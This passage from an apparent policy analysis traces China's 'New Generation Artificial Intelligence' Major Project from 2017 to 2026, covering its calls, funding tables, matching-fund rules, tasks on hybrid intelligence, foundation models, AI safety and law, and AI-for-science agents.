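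Recent work mostly supports this division. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments align AI companies with central goals more through financial support than through commands. Yang and Zhang, writing after the legislature's session in March 2026, stress that China's leading AI firms are private. Bartley partly disagrees, arguing that the Communist Party now treats AI as a matter of national security and has tightened its control over local governments and firms. This claim concerns changes since 2017, so it does not show that the plan began as a tight chain of command.

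A signal also works only if the people who receive it have money to spend. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan considers the 2017 plan more important than the AI Plus opinions of 2025, and expects the opinions to set off a similar chain of lesser policies. But Sheehan and MERICS, a German research institute on China, both point out that local governments are now short of cash, and private investment has slumped. Research that depends on central grants is less affected, as long as the central government keeps paying.

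## What became of the Major Project between 2017 and 2026?

MOST launched the 2017 plan and the Major Project together at a meeting on 15 November 2017, four months after the plan's release. According to CSET, MOST used the same meeting to set up an office of members from 15 ministries and commissions to carry out the plan, and a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee to advise the government.

Pan Yunhe, who had proposed the five directions, headed the committee. Sixteen other members were also academicians, five were professors or researchers, and five came from industry. The scientific elite that had asked for the programme therefore also dominated the committee advising on it. The committee may not have given much advice as a body. CSET found Chinese media reports of only one later event that all its members attended, a work conference in February 2019, though others may have gone unreported.

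Officials based each of the Major Project's calls for applications on a document called the "implementation scheme". MOST (2021) cites it by name in the notice for that year's call, but it is unclear whether the ministry published the text. Each call repeats the project's overall aim and lists that year's tasks, but does not give a budget for the whole period up to 2030.

A consultation draft of the 2018 call, also from the Ministry of Science and Technology, had 17 tasks, one more than the final version. Officials dropped a task to build an open-source AI platform and a prototype operating system, which is surprising because the Major Project was supposed to share its results under the 2017 plan. They also added work on defending neural networks against attack.

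Other ministries issued their own AI plans. The industry ministry's action plan of December 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set targets for products. By 2020, for example, Chinese speech recognition was to be 96% accurate on average, and China was to have AI chips capable of 128 trillion calculations a second. The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) set goals for universities for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and covered degree courses and textbooks as well as research. It also encouraged universities to take on major national research tasks, which probably led some to apply to the Major Project.

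### The calls from 2018 to 2022

The next known call after 2018 was MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, which offered less money for more tasks and added uses of AI in factories and hospitals. A year later, MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* put more weight on chips and software and added three tasks on epidemics and other emergencies. The last known call under the original name is MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, issued on 12 August 2022.

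| Call | Tasks | Basic theory tasks | Planned central funding (million yuan) | Minimum matching funds per yuan of central money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 7 | 870 | Theory: none; common technologies: 1; sensors and chips: 2 |
| 2020 | 22 | 5 | 560 | Theory: none; chips: 1; all others: 2 |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 | 534 | Theory: none; two farming tasks: 4; all others: 2 |
| 2022 | 16 | 2 | 472 | Theory, AI law and one science task: none; all others: 2 |
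| **Total** | **75** | **17** | **2,436** | |

The total of 2.436 billion yuan is only a rough guide to what the government spent. It may be too low, because it is uncertain whether MOST issued calls for 2019, 2023 or 2024. A draft of the 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, was labelled "first batch", so officials may have considered a second one that year. But the figures are estimates made before the competition, and under the 2021 rules MOST would not go ahead with an open task unless more teams applied than it planned to fund.

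The programme was small for a Chinese megaproject. Wan Gang's figure of 180 billion yuan for ten megaprojects between 2011 and 2015 works out at 3.6 billion a year for each, while the four AI calls average about 0.5 billion a year from 2018 to 2022. Wan's figure may include money from outside the central budget, in which case the real gap is smaller. The 560 million yuan in the 2020 call was less than 0.2% of the size of the AI industry it was meant to help, by CAICT's count for that year.

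Planned funding fell by 46% between the 2018 and 2022 calls, and the number of theory tasks fell from seven to two. The drop in tasks overstates the shift away from theory, because MOST was willing to fund more teams for each theory task. In 2020 it could fund up to 26 theory projects, ten of them for researchers born in 1980 or later, and between 17 and 34 projects in all other areas. But the theory teams were small, with at most two institutions each, so their grants were probably small too.

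MOST asked for no matching funds in basic theory, where companies have little reason to pay. In 2018 it required chip teams to raise two yuan for every yuan of grant money, and common-technology teams to raise one. In 2020 it required one yuan from chip teams and two from common-technology teams. MOST gave no reason for the change, but the only chip task in 2020 was for an experimental design modelled on the brain, which would have had difficulty attracting investors.

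The rules on sharing results became stricter. In 2018 MOST encouraged teams to release code and data. By 2020 it had made open-source release a target for the theory projects, and in 2022 it required teams working on large AI models to use permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the software with few conditions. This partly made up for the platform task that officials had dropped from the 2018 draft. But the ministry became less open about the calls. It marked the notice of the 2021 call for public release, while a note on the 2022 call restricts access to registered users of the government's research management system.

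### Hybrid intelligence, from the plan to the calls

Hybrid enhanced intelligence shows how officials turned a direction in the plan into research tasks. In the 2018 call, the Ministry of Science and Technology listed it as task 1.6, "human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence". Teams had to model a job, its surroundings and the behaviour of the people doing it, under uncertain and changing conditions. They then had to develop learning methods that keep a person involved in the machine's decisions, and ways to evaluate the result.

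One stated purpose was to avoid bad decisions and "loss of control of the system" caused by the limits of AI technology. The concern was that a machine might fail in a situation its designers did not foresee, rather than the current worry that advanced AI might escape human control. A person who was already involved could step in when the machine failed. The task had no measurable target.

Later calls set more specific targets. In 2020 MOST asked for a car that a person and a computer drive together, an example from the 2017 plan. The car had to have a way of deciding whether the person or the computer was in control in an emergency, and drivers had to rate it at least eight out of ten for predictability and satisfaction. In 2021 the ministry asked for software that could debate difficult diagnoses with doctors and patients. In double-blind tests on real cases, doctors working with the software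 had to score higher on average than teams of doctors without it. This was a good target because it tests whether the software adds anything to what doctors can do on their own.

The 2022 version was a general task on human-machine cooperation, for uses such as smart car cockpits. Teams had to reduce the user's mental effort by at least 10% and raise efficiency by 20%. The direction therefore lasted through all four calls, although "hybrid intelligence" had broadened to cover almost any product with a human user.

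### When language models entered the calls

Language models are absent from the five directions and the 2018 call's tasks, and first appear in 2020, in a theory task on understanding natural language. MOST wanted teams to build systems that learned from huge amounts of internet text, and to provide "general language models" as a basic tool for other AI research. The systems had to match people on at least five tasks that involved analysing or writing text. But the ministry also expected teams to rely on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), so its approach only partly matched the one behind today's chatbots.

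The clear change came in August 2022, with a task on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. MOST wanted methods that could train models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters of a thousand machines with Chinese chips. It planned to support up to eight projects for one year and then keep supporting the best. Another task was to shrink models of more than a trillion parameters by 90%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy, so that the smaller versions could run on users' own devices.

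OpenAI released ChatGPT more than three months later, at the end of November 2022, so officials were not reacting to it. They were still behind the field, since OpenAI had described the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020.

The grants were modest. Excluding 40 million yuan for young scientists, the 2022 budget comes to roughly 10 to 13 million yuan per project if MOST filled every place. Matching funds would have raised that to 30 to 40 million for a typical foundation-model team. That could pay for useful research on training methods, but probably not for a long effort to build models that compete with those of large companies.

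### Safety and law

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and most of the tasks that mention it are about protecting AI systems from attackers or faults. The main task, in 2020, was to develop a theory of AI safety and a platform for checking AI systems. Teams had to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as specified, on at least three common types of neural network with a million parameters or more. They also had to test defences on networks with about 100 million parameters.

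In 2022 the ministry was funding methods to train models 100,000 times larger than the 2020 minimum for verification. Formal verification becomes much harder as networks grow, so a team could have met the 2020 target without being able to verify any of the models in the 2022 call.

In 2021 MOST turned to privacy, asking for ways to train a shared model across a million devices without collecting everyone's data in one place. It also asked for ways to detect "poisoned" data planted by an attacker. The same call included a theory task on cause and effect, partly to make AI systems more robust and easier to explain.

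The 2022 task on legislation for trustworthy AI was unusual because it funded legal research. The team had to examine how well at least ten existing legal rules work for AI, assess the law in two industries such as self-driving cars and medicine, and design a system for rating the risks of AI products. It also had to study how to audit algorithms for transparency, fairness and human control. It had to produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards and reports, which is an easy target to meet. MOST required no matching funds, which was sensible because a company that paid for the work would have had an interest in the result.

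Some "risk" research had little to do with making AI safe. One 2020 task was to build a system that gathers information from 100,000 public sources in more than 20 languages and warns of social risks. None of the tasks in these four calls or the June 2026 call concerns an AI system that deceives its users or resists correction. This omission is understandable for 2018 but harder to explain in 2026, when the Major Project was paying for AI agents that plan experiments.

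### A new name and a new office

Sometime between August 2022 and November 2025, the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project of Science and Technology Innovation 2030 became the New Generation Artificial Intelligence National Science and Technology Major Project. The new name appears in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), a news item of 14 November 2025.

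The government seems to have merged the Science and Technology Innovation 2030 projects with the 2006 megaprojects, whose official title was already "National Science and Technology Major Project". In 2021 MOST's limits on how many grants a scientist could hold listed the two groups separately. The limits for 2026, summarised in NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), mention only National Science and Technology Major Projects. The brain-science programme now has that title too.

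The management also changed. Until 2022 MOST issued the calls itself and left reviewing to specialised agencies. Its High Technology Research and Development Center was the contact for applicants. Now the Major Project has its own office, which issues the calls, checks applications and organises the interviews at which scientists defend their proposals, though applicants still use MOST's website.

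It is less clear who oversees the office. In the June 2026 call, the office tells winning teams to integrate their work as the "responsible unit" requires, but does not name that unit. The National Natural Science Foundation (2026) names itself as the responsible unit for the brain-science programme.

The overall aim also changed. From 2018 to 2022, each call described it in terms of the five directions. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* omits them and uses wording very close to the 2017 plan's 2030 goal of leading the world in AI. It also restores the plan's reference to national defence, which the aim in the earlier calls did not include, but not the plan's targets for the size of the industry.

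### AI for science in 2026

All six tasks in the June 2026 call are about using AI in scientific research, and projects last two years, compared with three to five for most earlier ones. The Major Project already had two such tasks in 2022, and in 2025 the State Council put science first among the actions in its AI Plus opinions.

The largest task is to build scientific agents, programs that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The office planned up to 18 projects in nine fields, including chemistry, drug development, materials and quantum technology. Two tasks deal with preparing scientific data, and two with storage and software for supercomputers.

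The last task is to detect and repair scientific hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Three competing teams must build tools that catch invented citations, reversed cause and effect, and impossible experiments. The tools must find at least 90% of fake citations, but need to cut the average rate of hallucinations in real use by only 15%. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because errors in practice are more varied than those in a test set.

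The targets for agents are much bolder. They include a success rate of at least 95% on a field's main tasks, 30,000 scientific users and five scientific "breakthroughs", all within two years. The office does not define a breakthrough, so teams will have some freedom to decide what counts.

Every task requires at least four yuan of matching funds for each yuan of central money. In 2022, teams using AI on major scientific problems needed none. On 5 November 2026, *Tianjin Daily* reported that a team led by Tianjin University had started work on one of the new projects, an agent for materials science. The central government was paying 20 million yuan of its 100 million yuan budget. If all 18 agent projects received the same grant, the central government would spend 360 million yuan and the teams would have to find 1.44 billion.

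The high ratio lets the same amount of central money support more research, and it gives companies and local governments a reason to care whether the results are useful. It also favours teams with rich partners over those with the best ideas. The requirement may be as strict as in the brain-science programme, where contributors must promise a definite sum in writing, normally in cash, and applicants cannot count government money meant for other research.

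The programme was still active at the end of 2026. In its notice of 27 November, the office opened the first call for 2027 and allowed approved institutions in Hong Kong and Macau to lead projects.

### Evidence of funded research

Several grants can be matched to tasks in the calls. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's project on "causal computing" fits the 2018 task on drawing causal conclusions from text, images and sound. In November 2026 Shangguan News reported the start of another project on agents for materials research, led by the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics. There were to be up to 18 projects in nine fields, so this one and the Tianjin project are probably the two winners in materials. These reports show that the money reached research teams, but both agent projects are too new to have results.

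Researchers usually list their grants at the end of a paper, so scientific papers can show which teams received money and what they worked on. They are poor evidence of what the Major Project achieved, because a team with several grants may list them all and might have written the same paper without this one. A project can also produce many papers and still miss its targets. In 2022 MOST required the foundation-model teams to take common tests on a designated platform and used the scores to help decide who received more money. Those scores would be much better evidence than a count of papers.
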